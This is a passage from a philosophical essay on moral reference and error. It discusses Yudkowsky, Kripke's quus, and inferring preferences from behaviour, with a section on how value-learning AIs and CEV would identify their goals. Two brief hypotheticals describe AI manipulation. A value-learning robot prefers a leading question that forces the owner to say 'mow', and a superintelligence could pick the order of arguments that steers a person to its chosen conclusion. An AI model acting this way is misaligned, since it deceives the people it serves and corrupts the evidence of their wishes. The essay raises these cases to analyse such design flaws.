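In his next essay Yudkowsky lists the ways such a dispute can arise. Bob and Sally now have a bomb to disarm, and they disagree about the output of Enamuh ("humane" spelled backwards). Bob says it is "cut the blue wire", and Sally says it is "cut the brown wire". One of them may have applied Enamuh's rules wrongly, as people do when they multiply. One may be mistaken about the wiring. Or they may be using one name for two things, Enamuh_Bob and Enamuh_Sally, in which case both are making an error by sharing the name. That error is harmless if the two differ only in the sixth decimal place and give the same wire. More than one of these explanations may be true.

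Yudkowsky also considers a Meta-Enamuh, a further process whose output is Enamuh. Bob or Sally could be wrong about it in any of the same ways. Meta-Enamuh resembles the reference-fixing rule, F. But Yudkowsky puts the extrapolation inside the moral function. He says that morality includes a specification of how it changes, so it is not a guess at what some outside process would produce.

Yudkowsky returns to calculators to explain miscalculation. Suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor in a calculator, and it displays 1,959 as the product of 19 and 103 instead of 1,957. Every particle in it has still obeyed the laws of physics. We call the answer wrong because we took the device to be multiplying, and it has departed from that model. If nine other calculators show 1,957, that is good evidence for that answer, but a majority doesn't make an answer correct. And if every calculator had a one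 in ten chance of error, none of them could serve as the standard. Yudkowsky therefore compares them all with an idealized question that no particular machine embodies. He says the faulty calculator has answered a different question from the one we had in mind.

That remark raises a problem for Bob's case. The calculator's 1,959 is an error, rather than the right answer to an odder question, because someone outside the calculator wanted to multiply. One commenter pointed out that people design calculators to answer mathematical questions, while natural selection "designed" humans only to make more copies of genes. So nobody had a moral question in mind for Bob to answer. Another commenter noted that we can check a calculator by counting 103 rows of 19 pebbles, but for morality we have only other calculators. If 90% of them showed 1,967 and there were no pebbles, it is unclear how anyone would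 discover that they were wrong.

Chappell asked the general question in a comment on the same essay. If Bob and Sally disagree, which facts "about their dispositions and such" would make it true that they mean different things, rather than that they share a meaning and one of them has miscalculated? He suspected that the facts would leave the matter wide open.

### Correctability as a test

One reader answered with the simple rule of using the computation in Bob's own brain. Chappell said this only raised his question again, because which computation we find in a brain depends on how we abstract and idealize it. We could describe the damaged calculator as multiplying if we leave out the cosmic ray, or as computing a function that returns 1,959 for 19 and 103 if we include it.

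Another reply was that physical facts never fully settle which computation something is performing, yet engineers still build bridges that stand up. That is a fair point about engineering, but a bridge built on a bad model eventually sags, and we don't know what would similarly reveal a bad model of Bob's morality.

A more promising proposal was that we can tell a miscalculation by whether the person is open to correction. If Bob has miscalculated, someone can show him the mistake and he will then calculate correctly. If his idealized calculation differs from Sally's, no demonstration will make them agree, and the two of them "would simply become enemies". This fits how we treat mistakes in arithmetic. A shop assistant who has given the wrong change will usually accept the correction when a customer recounts the coins, and we conclude that he was trying to subtract all along.

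Chappell objected that Bob might be open to correction in several directions, depending on which argument he heard first. Chappell also objected that on this test nobody can be stubbornly wrong, yet many people who are wrong are impossible to persuade. If Bob holds inconsistent moral beliefs and nothing anyone says will move him, the test implies that he hasn't miscalculated and that the contradictions are apparently part of his true morality.

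A defender of the test could answer the objection about stubbornness by treating correctability as evidence of error rather than as what makes something an error. A stubborn person could then be wrong, just as a patient can have a disease that the usual test misses. But the defender would still have to explain what an error is.

### Plus and quus

The same difficulty arises for addition. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out its main example. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

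x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic grants that she remembers perfectly and calculates without error, and he agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He doubts only that her word "plus" referred to addition, since every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The entry says that 125 is correct in an arithmetical sense, because addition returns it, and in a meta-linguistic sense, because she meant addition by "plus". Similarly, output uncertainty is about what a function returns, while identification uncertainty is about which function a word refers to.

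She might reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can say that by "count" she meant quount, which gives the same result as counting for every heap she has come across so far. He can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way.

Kripke calls the sceptic's hypothesis wild, and nobody believes it. Its moral counterparts are harder to dismiss. Infinitely many functions match every moral verdict Bob has ever given but differ on the next one. In arithmetic, an exception at 57 looks contrived, but ordinary morality has plenty of exceptions. For example, most people think lying is wrong, but not when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Someone who didn't share our morality might find that exception as arbitrary as the one at 57.

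This also weakens a reply the philosopher David Lewis made to Kripke's sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Lewis thought that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, because quadding involves doing something different once the numbers get big. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", meaning the "or else 5". Paul Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both properties in the physical world and mathematical functions. Lewis's reply has a further problem when applied to morality, because Yudkowsky's function is already an enormous list of considerations, and adding one more exception would barely make it less natural.

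### What a person would say

A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would shatter if a rock hit it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, and some use dispositions to answer the sceptic. They say the woman meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her. This answer should appeal to Yudkowsky, who counts Bob's responses to arguments he has never heard as part of Bob's morality.

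Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. A function that matches addition for every pair she could handle, and returns 5 for the rest, fits everything she would ever say. Kripke says it doesn't help to ask what she would answer with a bigger brain and a much longer life, because we have no idea what such a person would do. The extra brain matter might drive her mad. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, we have assumed what we set out to explain. Yudkowsky's idea of what people would believe after a million years of thought needs a similar stipulation, that they would reason well and not go mad.

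Errors are a more serious problem for Bob's case. Suppose a man answers 10 when asked for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6, and 12 for 6 + 7. We would naturally say that he means addition and keeps making the same mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, we can't say this, because he means whichever function he is disposed to compute, and he computes it perfectly. He is then like Yudkowsky's self-predicting calculator, which is right whatever it displays.

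The philosopher Jared Warren tries to allow for errors by counting only what people say in normal situations, when they are not, for instance, drunk or exhausted. In those situations, someone who means addition has a stable disposition to give the sum, meaning that as she answers more questions, the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero. This may not be enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because she could mean some other function and be stably disposed to miscalculate it by giving the sum. To exclude this, it seems we would have to include what she means in our description of a normal situation.

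Moral verdicts pose a problem even for a reader who finds that objection far-fetched. Bob's upbringing affects his judgement even when he is sober and well rested. A landowner who profits from serfdom may defend it most fluently when he is well rested. If we treat only drunkenness, exhaustion and the like as sources of error, we have to accept such people's verdicts as the output of their moral functions.

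Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines what she means. Instead, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases for us to treat her as one of us. A community can use this standard to correct the man who says that 6 + 5 is 10. The standard is less useful for judging answers about abortion, because the community is divided. In a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery, it would seem to count against the first few people who didn't.

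Some philosophers respond that meaning is a basic fact, which we can't explain in terms of anything else. If so, Bob and Sally either mean the same thing by "wrong" or they don't, and Chappell should not expect more basic facts to settle which. Kripke thought this left the nature of meaning "completely mysterious". In practice, an observer would also still have to work out which explanation is correct.

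### One verdict and two explanations

An observer who hears a surprising verdict has to decide how likely it is to be a mistake. In a hypothetical example, Tomas says it is permissible for him to read his sixteen-year-old daughter's diary. His friend Ines has two candidates for his moral function. She gives a probability of 0.8 to the one that forbids reading the diary and 0.2 to the one that permits it.

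Suppose Tomas has a 10% rate of performance error, which means that one verdict in ten departs from what his own function returns. Then he had a 0.1 chance of saying "permitted" if his function forbids the act, and a 0.9 chance if it permits the act. By Bayes' theorem, Ines's probability that his function forbids it becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

With a 30% error rate it becomes

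(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

So the same remark should convince her that she probably had the wrong function in mind if Tomas is fairly reliable, and that he probably made a mistake if he isn't. The two explanations are equally likely if his error rate is 20%.

Ines could ask Tomas again. If his errors are independent, like typing mistakes, repetition works well. With a 30% error rate, her probability that his function forbids the act drops to 0.42 after he has said "permitted" twice, and to 0.05 after five times. But Tomas may be saying it because he is frightened for his daughter. He will be just as frightened tomorrow, so if fear has reversed his verdict once, it will reverse it every time. In that case his later answers add nothing to his first, and Ines should stay at 0.63.

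His errors could also be a mixture. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something lasting has reversed his verdict on this question, and that he otherwise slips one time in eight. The overall error rate is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. By asking him many times, Ines can discover his settled answer and ignore the slips. If that answer is "permitted", her probability that his function forbids the act is

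(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

No further repetition will move it.

She would do better to change the circumstances and ask whether a neighbour may read his own daughter's diary. If Tomas says certainly not, his fear looks like the source of the error, unless the two girls' situations differ in some way that his function takes into account.

So far we have assumed that Ines knows Tomas's error rate. To measure it, she would need to compare his verdicts with his moral function, which is what she is trying to find. Suppose she thinks rates of 10% and 30% are equally likely. When Tomas says "permitted", her probability that his function forbids the act falls to 0.5, and her probability that he has the higher error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.59. More verdicts won't necessarily settle either question. If 30 of his last 100 verdicts conflict with the function she had in mind, he may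 have that function and err 30% of the time, or he may have a different function and make no errors.

### Goals, errors and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem remains even for someone who knows everything about a person's behaviour. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer people's goals from what they do. They write π for a person's policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving each act in each situation a score from −1 to 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An account of the person is a pair of p and R that gives the right behaviour:

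p(R) = π

The assumption that the observer already knows π completely removes Kripke's worry about finite dispositions and leaves only the question of which behaviour is an error.

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function R with a planner that produces the behaviour π whatever reward function it is given. Tomas might want only paperclips, and be so bad at getting them that he lives exactly as he does now. Someone who wants to help him has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

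The paperclip account is obviously contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest program that can write it out. They find that this measure doesn't favour the sensible accounts, because the accounts in the table are also simple.

| Goals | Planner | Errors on this account |
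|---|---|---|
| None, since every act scores 0 | Produces π whatever the goals are | None |
| Doing exactly what π specifies, which scores 1, while anything else scores 0 | Picks the act with the highest immediate score | None |
| Avoiding what π specifies, which scores −1, while anything else scores 0 | Picks the act with the lowest immediate score | Every act |
| The opposite of the person's real goals | Treats any goals as the real planner would treat their opposite | The person's successes count as failures |

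In any account that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the accounts in the top three rows, so these are at most slightly longer than the shortest account that fits. The bottom row is the true account with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

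A sensible account of Tomas probably needs a much longer program, because it has to specify which of his acts are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe this bias fully, we would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

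Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture with supporting arguments. Their results about the simple accounts also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true account is written as a single 0. They find that measures of simplicity that include a program's running time don't solve the problem either.

We can apply the theorem to moral verdicts by letting R be Tomas's moral function and p whatever turns its outputs into what he says. On the reversed account, he always says the opposite of what his function returns. Ines ruled this out only by assuming that he is right more often than not. If he were wrong 90% of the time, and she were 80% confident that his function forbids the act, hearing him say "permitted" should raise her confidence to 97%.

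The theorem also affects the correctability test, because π covers every situation and so already includes what Tomas would do if shown an argument and whether he would ever back down. Chappell asked which facts about people's dispositions would distinguish a different function from a miscalculation. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, even all of those facts, together with a preference for simplicity, would not be enough to tell the two apart.

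### Assumptions that restore an answer

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions are partly about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise.

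A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value to the person. If leaving the diary alone is worth 2 units more to Tomas than reading it, he will read it about 12% of the time, or 1/(1 + e²). If the difference is only 1 unit, he will read it 27% of the time. Under this assumption, errors are rarer when more is at stake, and an observer can infer how much a person values an act from how often they do it.

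But the formula gives the wrong answer when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If Tomas reads the diary on nine evenings out of ten, the formula implies that reading it is worth 2.2 units more to him than leaving it alone, even if he says he is ashamed and can't stop himself. Owain Evans and colleagues have addressed some failures of this kind by building particular biases into the planner, such as overweighting the near future. Another approach that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational.

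Any of these assumptions can produce a definite answer, but we can't tell from the behaviour which one to use. On the fixed-computation view, the reference-fixing rule therefore has to include a theory of error. Ku's program includes one, since it discounts changes of value that do not follow from a person's own standards. A different theory of error might give a different moral function for the same brain. This is harmless when every plausible theory gives the same result for a person, but when they differ, there may be no fact about whether Bob has miscalculated, unless something makes one theory the correct one.

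Yudkowsky could say that choosing a theory of error is itself a moral judgement, as he said of choosing a method of extrapolation. Bob would then use his morality to decide which of his verdicts are mistakes. That seems close to what people do, but if Bob is wrong about which verdicts are mistakes, he has nothing else to check his judgement against.

### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem concerns what people do, and two people can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in an appendix. Alice has a full house, and Bob (a different Bob) can beat it only with a particular pair of tens. From the cards alone this is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite goals could explain her choice. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted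 to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

The appendix gives a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 0.5. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money, but only if the variable named as her chance of winning does represent that chance. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so we would first have to work out what its states represent.

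Suppose a scan showed that the process behind most of Tomas's verdicts about privacy had reached "forbidden", and that a fear response had then blocked it. This would be better evidence of an error than asking him the same question five times. But an observer who treats the scan as evidence of an error has already decided that fear is interfering with the moral function. Another observer, looking at the same scan, might think that fear for one's child is one of the things the function properly takes into account.

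We could reduce this circularity by studying how fear affects tasks whose answers we can check independently. If fear makes Tomas misread timetables and get sums wrong, and the same brain process is at work when he thinks about the diary, we can justify discounting his verdict without relying on our moral opinions. This wouldn't help with errors that affect only moral judgement, and it wouldn't prove that a process that spoils arithmetic has no proper role in ethics.

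Tomas's explanation might also help. If he says he is allowed to read the diary because his daughter is secretly meeting a dangerous man, Ines can find out whether she is. If she isn't, he was mistaken about the facts, and his verdict is little evidence of whether his function forbids reading the diary in the actual case. If he says parents are allowed to read anything in their own house, that is evidence that his function is the one that permits reading the diary.

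But people often reach a verdict by intuition and find the reasons later. One of Yudkowsky's readers, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, complained that the imagined computation resembled people's justifications more than the way they actually reach conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions altered how people described their own values, and evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. A person's explanation of a verdict is therefore also behaviour that may contain errors.

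The same is true of a retraction, though it can still be strong evidence. Suppose that 60% of people who have made this kind of error would withdraw their verdict after thinking it over calmly, as would 10% of people who had calculated correctly. Using the 30% error rate, Ines starts with a probability of 0.63 that Tomas's function forbids reading the diary. That probability rises to 0.91 if he withdraws his verdict and falls to 0.43 if he stands by it.

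To estimate the 60% and the 10%, someone must first sort past verdicts into errors and correct calculations. We can't avoid this by defining an error as any verdict the person would withdraw after calm thought. That would raise the 60% to 100%, and Ines would have to conclude from Tomas's refusal to back down that his function certainly permits him to read the diary.

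## Whether the computation can be identified before it is run

Ines tried to find out which moral function Tomas has before asking what it returns for the diary. Nadia also started with the function, listing two candidates and giving each a credence. Nobody can run a program before choosing one, so this order seems natural. But choosing the program may itself take a long calculation, and some of our reasons for choosing it may be verdicts we expect it to return.

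The formulas M = F(b) and M(s) combine into a single expression:

verdict = F(b)(s)

As before, F is the reference-fixing rule, b stands for the facts about brains and usage, and s is the case. An example from arithmetic has the same form. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a number, b, and under F we multiply another number, s, by the b-th prime. If b is 1,000 and s is 12, the answer is 95,028, because the 1,000th prime is 7,919.

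Someone may not know the answer for any of four reasons. She may not know the number because she has not opened the envelope. She may know the number but not whether the rule multiplies it by the 1,000th prime or, say, by the sum of the first 1,000 whole numbers. She may know the number and the rule but not have worked out the 1,000th prime. Or she may know that she has to multiply the number by 7,919 but not have done the multiplication.

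Nadia may not know the answer about the care home for the same four reasons. She may not know some fact about her own brain, such as whether she would accept a particular argument for honouring her father's earlier wishes. She may not know which rule is correct, for example whether it depends on her own dispositions or on her whole community's. If the rule extrapolates her values, she may have the right rule and a perfect scan of her brain but not know how years of reflection would change those values. And once she has the resulting function, she may still have to apply it to the care home.

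Nadia has identification uncertainty because she doesn't yet know which function is the moral one. Output uncertainty concerns only what a known function returns for the care home. But even if she knew the rule F and her brain b, she would still have to calculate F(b), just as she would have to calculate the 1,000th prime, and learning more about her brain wouldn't replace that calculation. Identifying the function is therefore partly a logical problem, even for someone who thinks that facts about brains determine the answer.

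Once Nadia knows F and b, whether she has identified the function depends on what counts as identifying it. "The 1,000th prime" describes exactly one number, and a computer could use that description without anyone writing down 7,919. Similarly, Nadia could tell a computer to "work out F(b), then apply it to the care home". She would then have a procedure for the whole question, and everything she still didn't know would be output uncertainty. If we require her to write the function out first, some of that ignorance becomes identification uncertainty. This is why Ord's Mary was hard to classify.

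People can sometimes know something about a function's output before anyone has written out the function. If the answer is twelve times a whole number sealed in an envelope, a person can know that the answer is even without opening the envelope, because twelve times any whole number is even.

### Doubt about the rule itself

It is less clear how to resolve a doubt about F. One view is that linguists and philosophers can investigate F empirically, like any other regularity in how people use words. They propose a rule, work out what it implies about particular words, and reject it if the results are wrong. Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, give the example of theories about names, which philosophers expect to make "Madagascar" refer to Madagascar. That test relies on everyone already knowing what the name refers to, so to test a rule for "right" in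 the same way, we would have to start with some acts that we already take to be right.

The empirical view may also lead to a regress. If facts about usage determine F, then some further rule takes those facts and returns F, and Nadia needs to know that rule too. A defender could reply that F needs no further rule, just as planets follow the law of gravity without a second law that makes them follow it. This stops the regress, but we can't observe a word referring to something as we can observe planets moving.

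Another view is that anyone who understands moral words already has what she needs to find F. We decide whether XYZ is water by thinking about the Twin Earth story, not by doing experiments. The philosophers Laura and François Schroeter, whom Hambly and Yeo quote, think we can in effect build a theory of what determines reference from speakers' own standards for reflecting on a topic. On this view, not knowing what F is, like not knowing what it returns, means that we haven't finished a calculation. But Boyd, Jackson, and Horgan and Timmons all understand the word "right", have thought about it for years, and disagree. They may not have finished the calculation, or speakers' standards may not select a single rule.

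Yudkowsky treats at least part of the choice as moral. In his exchange with Ord under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he marked several words in Ord's questions as needing moral evaluation. Ord disagreed, saying he meant only the most convincing arguments by "best", just as people speak of the best available scientific theory. When another commenter suggested the ideal of having understood all "relevant" arguments, Yudkowsky replied that using the word already assumes a distinction between influences we approve of and those we don't.

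Yudkowsky seems right about this part. A demagogue can make a terrible argument convincing, so a rule that counts whatever convinces people will differ from a rule that counts only good arguments, and a dictionary won't help anyone choose between them. The other two views explain some of what we know about F. People accuse one another of moral mistakes, and this fact about usage counts against a rule on which nobody makes them. Reflection on imaginary cases counts against other rules. But people who disagree about whether to include arguments that a person refuses to hear will probably talk about freedom and manipulation, which are moral subjects.

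### Two AIs that do not know their own goals

Two proposals for giving an AI a goal show how the same ignorance can be empirical in one design and logical in another. Both use utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that treats its utility function as an unknown. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning*, the designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on what the agent has done and observed. *Superintelligence 21* compares such an AI to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what the friend needs, and who can act on their best guesses while finding out more.

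To choose an action, as *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent considers every history that might follow. It scores each history using the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about:

value of action a = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

where h is a possible history and U a possible utility function.

Suppose a gardening robot thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be right. Mowing the lawn is worth 10 on one and −10 on the other, because it destroys the wild flowers. Leaving the lawn alone is worth 0 on both. Mowing without asking has an expected value of 0. Asking the owner first reduces the value of the outcome by 1, but if his answer settles which function is right, the robot either mows and gets 9 or leaves the lawn alone and gets −1. The average is 4, so the robot has a reason to ask.

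The robot's ignorance of its goal is only partly empirical. It has to observe the owner to find out, but what it learns also depends on P(U | h), which the designers had to supply. P(U | h) determines how strongly each observation supports each utility function, so it plays the role of F. If the designers wrote it so that the owner's words count and his dismay at the sight of the cut flowers doesn't, no observation will lead the robot to take his dismay into account.

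The designers' choice also determines whether the robot discovers its goal or creates it. Suppose the robot can phrase its question so that the owner always answers "mow", and this answer is conclusive under P(U | h) however the robot obtained it. The leading question then has a value of 9, and the robot will prefer it to the honest one. Like the self-predicting calculator, the robot would make its answer correct by producing it. To avoid this, the designers must ensure that, whatever the robot asks, the average of its possible later probabilities for each utility function equals its present probability.

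In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined the goal mathematically. He did not consider his definition an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI, but he thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that the designers mathematically model one human brain and specify an environment where it will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The goal, U, is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The essay compares this to letting n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly.

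*Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world, U, as how good the writer would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. Once the designers have entered the data about the brain and the program for its reflection, an AI with enough computing power could work out U without any more information from outside. No AI will have that much computing power, so it would have to reason about U indirectly. Christiano later acknowledged that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

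If someone built both AIs to serve Nadia, neither would know at first whether her utility function gives weight to a person's past wishes. Dewey's AI would lack b, the data about her brain, and would have to learn the answer by watching her. Christiano's would have both b and F from the start, but would still have to calculate F(b).

Neither design settles whether U is the moral function. Christiano's definition still returns a result if the data describe Nadia's brain badly or the simulated brain goes mad after 200 years of reflection. Adopting a definition removes the AI's doubt about what its goal is, but not the designers' doubt about whether they chose the right definition.

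### New observations and more calculation

The two kinds of ignorance differ in more than description. For a fixed stock of data, the difference is whether someone needs new observations or only more calculation. We can test this by imagining that they get unlimited computing power but no new data. Dewey's robot would still have to ask its owner about the flowers, while Christiano's AI would know U at once.

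This test works, but it makes a different distinction from the one between identification and output. Suppose Nadia is certain of F but has even odds on A and B, partly because she doesn't know some facts about her brain and partly because she hasn't finished the extrapolation. A scan would leave her 70% confident in either A or B, and she thinks the two results equally likely. Her credence that the move is right would then change from 0.55 to either 0.69 or 0.41, which on average would reduce her variance of 0.2475 by 0.0196. Finishing the extrapolation would remove another 0.1029, and applying the function to the care home would remove the last 0.125. Identification, which includes both the scan and the extrapolation, accounts for 49% of her variance if she does it first, but observation accounts for only 8%.

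The test also assumes that the person knows F, because the data don't support any conclusion without a rule for interpreting them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that someone with complete behavioural data and unlimited computing power would still need an assumption about what counts as an error.

In practice, people can often observe an answer instead of calculating it. A scientist with a complete scan of Nadia's brain could simulate how she would respond to a new argument about her father, which makes her response a logical question for the scientist. Nadia's brother could treat it as an empirical question and put the argument to her, which would be much faster.

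### Choosing how to extrapolate

Both the scientist and the brother know which argument they want to try, but a rule that extrapolates Nadia's values has to specify which arguments to include, how long to continue, and which changes to accept. Yudkowsky worked on this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), four years before his essays on metaethics, while trying to describe a goal for an AI. The paper starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

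Yudkowsky calls the procedure that gets from Fred's brain state to his volition a "dynamic", and it has much the same function as F. Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't make it a good one. He points out that someone could use the name for a procedure that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The diamond is an easy case because the Fred who knows where it is differs so little from the real one.

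In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people. Yudkowsky imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that he simply hates Steve. But Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his earlier plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. We could instead strengthen the hatred until Fred was ashamed of his scruples, but Yudkowsky prefers the gentler Fred because the real Fred wishes to become like him. Fred's wishes about his own character thus determine which of his other desires count, so they must be an input to the rule that computes his volition.

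How far to extrapolate is also a choice. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks a helpful friend should extrapolate only as far as the person would readily agree, partly because people are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". For infants, there may be no natural direction in which to extrapolate. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the idea that infants are supposed to become human adults. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating only from that mind might produce a very strange super-infant instead of a grown person. Deciding whether to accept that result requires a moral judgement.

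Even if choosing the rule is a moral matter, nobody can use the person's extrapolated values to choose it, because those values are what the rule is supposed to return. Replying to the commenter who suggested the ideal of understanding all relevant arguments, Yudkowsky insists on a well-defined order of operations, in which nothing uses a function before something has defined it. A definition of someone's extrapolated values as whatever those values imply they should be "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". The equation x = x similarly fails to pick out a number, since every number satisfies it.

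His solution is to begin with an extrapolation rule that the programmers have written out in full. They run it to get provisional values, then ask which rule a person with those values would recommend. They run that rule and repeat the process until a person with the resulting values would recommend the same rule that produced them. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, but the initial rule only has to be good enough to find a better one. With this method, nobody can identify the moral function before running anything, because the programmers have to run each provisional rule to get the next one.

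The method may also give different results from different starting points. Suppose Josef belongs to a strict religious community. A broad rule counts every argument he could understand, and a narrow rule counts only those he is willing to hear. Under the narrow rule, Josef never hears anything unsettling, and his values recommend the narrow rule. Under the broad rule, he reads widely, comes to think that everyone should, and recommends the broad rule. Each rule passes its own test, so the test cannot be used to choose between them.

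Yudkowsky expected that initial definitions might lead to different self-consistent end points in this way. He hoped one would stand out as the best. If several were satisfactory, he was willing to accept any of them, as long as people ended up in what he called a "Nice Place to Live". This may be reasonable for someone who has to build something, but it doesn't help us decide which function Josef's word "right" refers to.

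### When the order of arguments matters

Even with one agreed rule, Josef's values may depend on the order in which he hears arguments. Suppose he hears two, one that an animal's pain matters as much as an equal human pain, and another that a moral claim is probably mistaken if it conflicts with what one's community has long accepted. Josef's community has always eaten animals that suffered. If he hears the argument from tradition first, he accepts it and uses it to dismiss the one about pain. If he hears the argument about pain first, he accepts that instead, and later regards his community's treatment of animals as proof that tradition is a poor guide. In either case, nothing he hears afterwards changes his mind.

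Yudkowsky thinks that, for ordinary human purposes, anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you. But a superintelligent AI could search an enormous number of sequences of arguments and pick one that leads to whatever conclusion it chooses. A commenter said that Yudkowsky would surely distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, but said he would trust others to give him drugs.

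Yudkowsky's idea of having an AI look for coherence across all the sequences would settle some questions. Both versions of Josef would probably condemn burning a cat for fun, so the order makes no difference there. They disagree about eating meat, and coherence can't resolve that. If 90% of the sequences ended in vegetarianism, someone would still have to decide whether 90% was enough. Someone also has to decide what counts as a sequence. The commenter Vladimir Nesov asked whether hitting a person with an iron rod is an argument, and whether "lying dead and gradually decaying" is coherent.

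Chappell drew a stronger conclusion from his point that Bob might be open to correction in several directions. If no later argument could shift Bob from whichever view he reached first, there would presumably be no fact about which view was the true output of his original morality. He imagined that such cases are very common and concluded that, if so, there are probably no facts at all about what any of our moralities are.

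This is different from uncertainty. If Josef is merely uncertain whether his moral function prohibits eating meat, the question has an answer he doesn't know. He can assign a probability to the prohibition, and someone who knew everything would know whether it holds. If Chappell is right about him, someone who knew everything about Josef's brain and had run every sequence would know that some end in vegetarianism and others don't, and there would be nothing further to find out. A credence of 0.5 would then be a mistake, because nothing could determine whether a bet on the answer had won. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky uses "spread" for any volition that is hard to predict, whether because of quantum chance, unknown facts or an intractable calculation. The term therefore doesn't distinguish cases where nobody can find the answer from cases where there isn't one, though it may be enough for an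 AI that has to decide whether to act.

Chappell's conclusion depends on how common such cases are, and he offered no evidence beyond what he imagined. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* had a similar worry about Ku's design, and thought that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined and that status games among the people around them play a big role. Some of these games may lead people to want to freeze their views against further reflection, as Josef does under the narrow rule. That suggests that people's values could go in several directions, but not that they would on every question.

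Finding a sequence of information that would lead Bob to a radically different view also doesn't show that there is no fact about his morality. A rule could give that sequence little weight if it changed his view by exhausting or deceiving him, as Ku's program does with distortions. If all the remaining sequences led to the same view, there would be a fact about Bob's morality under that rule. But whoever writes the rule has to decide what counts as exhausting or deceiving someone, and Yudkowsky accepts that this is a moral judgement.

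### Deriving ethics from a theory of reference

So far moral judgements have come into the choice of F. Hambly and Yeo ask what would follow if a philosopher settled F first and then tried to derive ethics from it. Applied to Boyd's theory, the derivation goes like this:

1. "Right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word in the appropriate way.
2. The property that regulates it in this way is, say, maximizing the satisfaction of desires.
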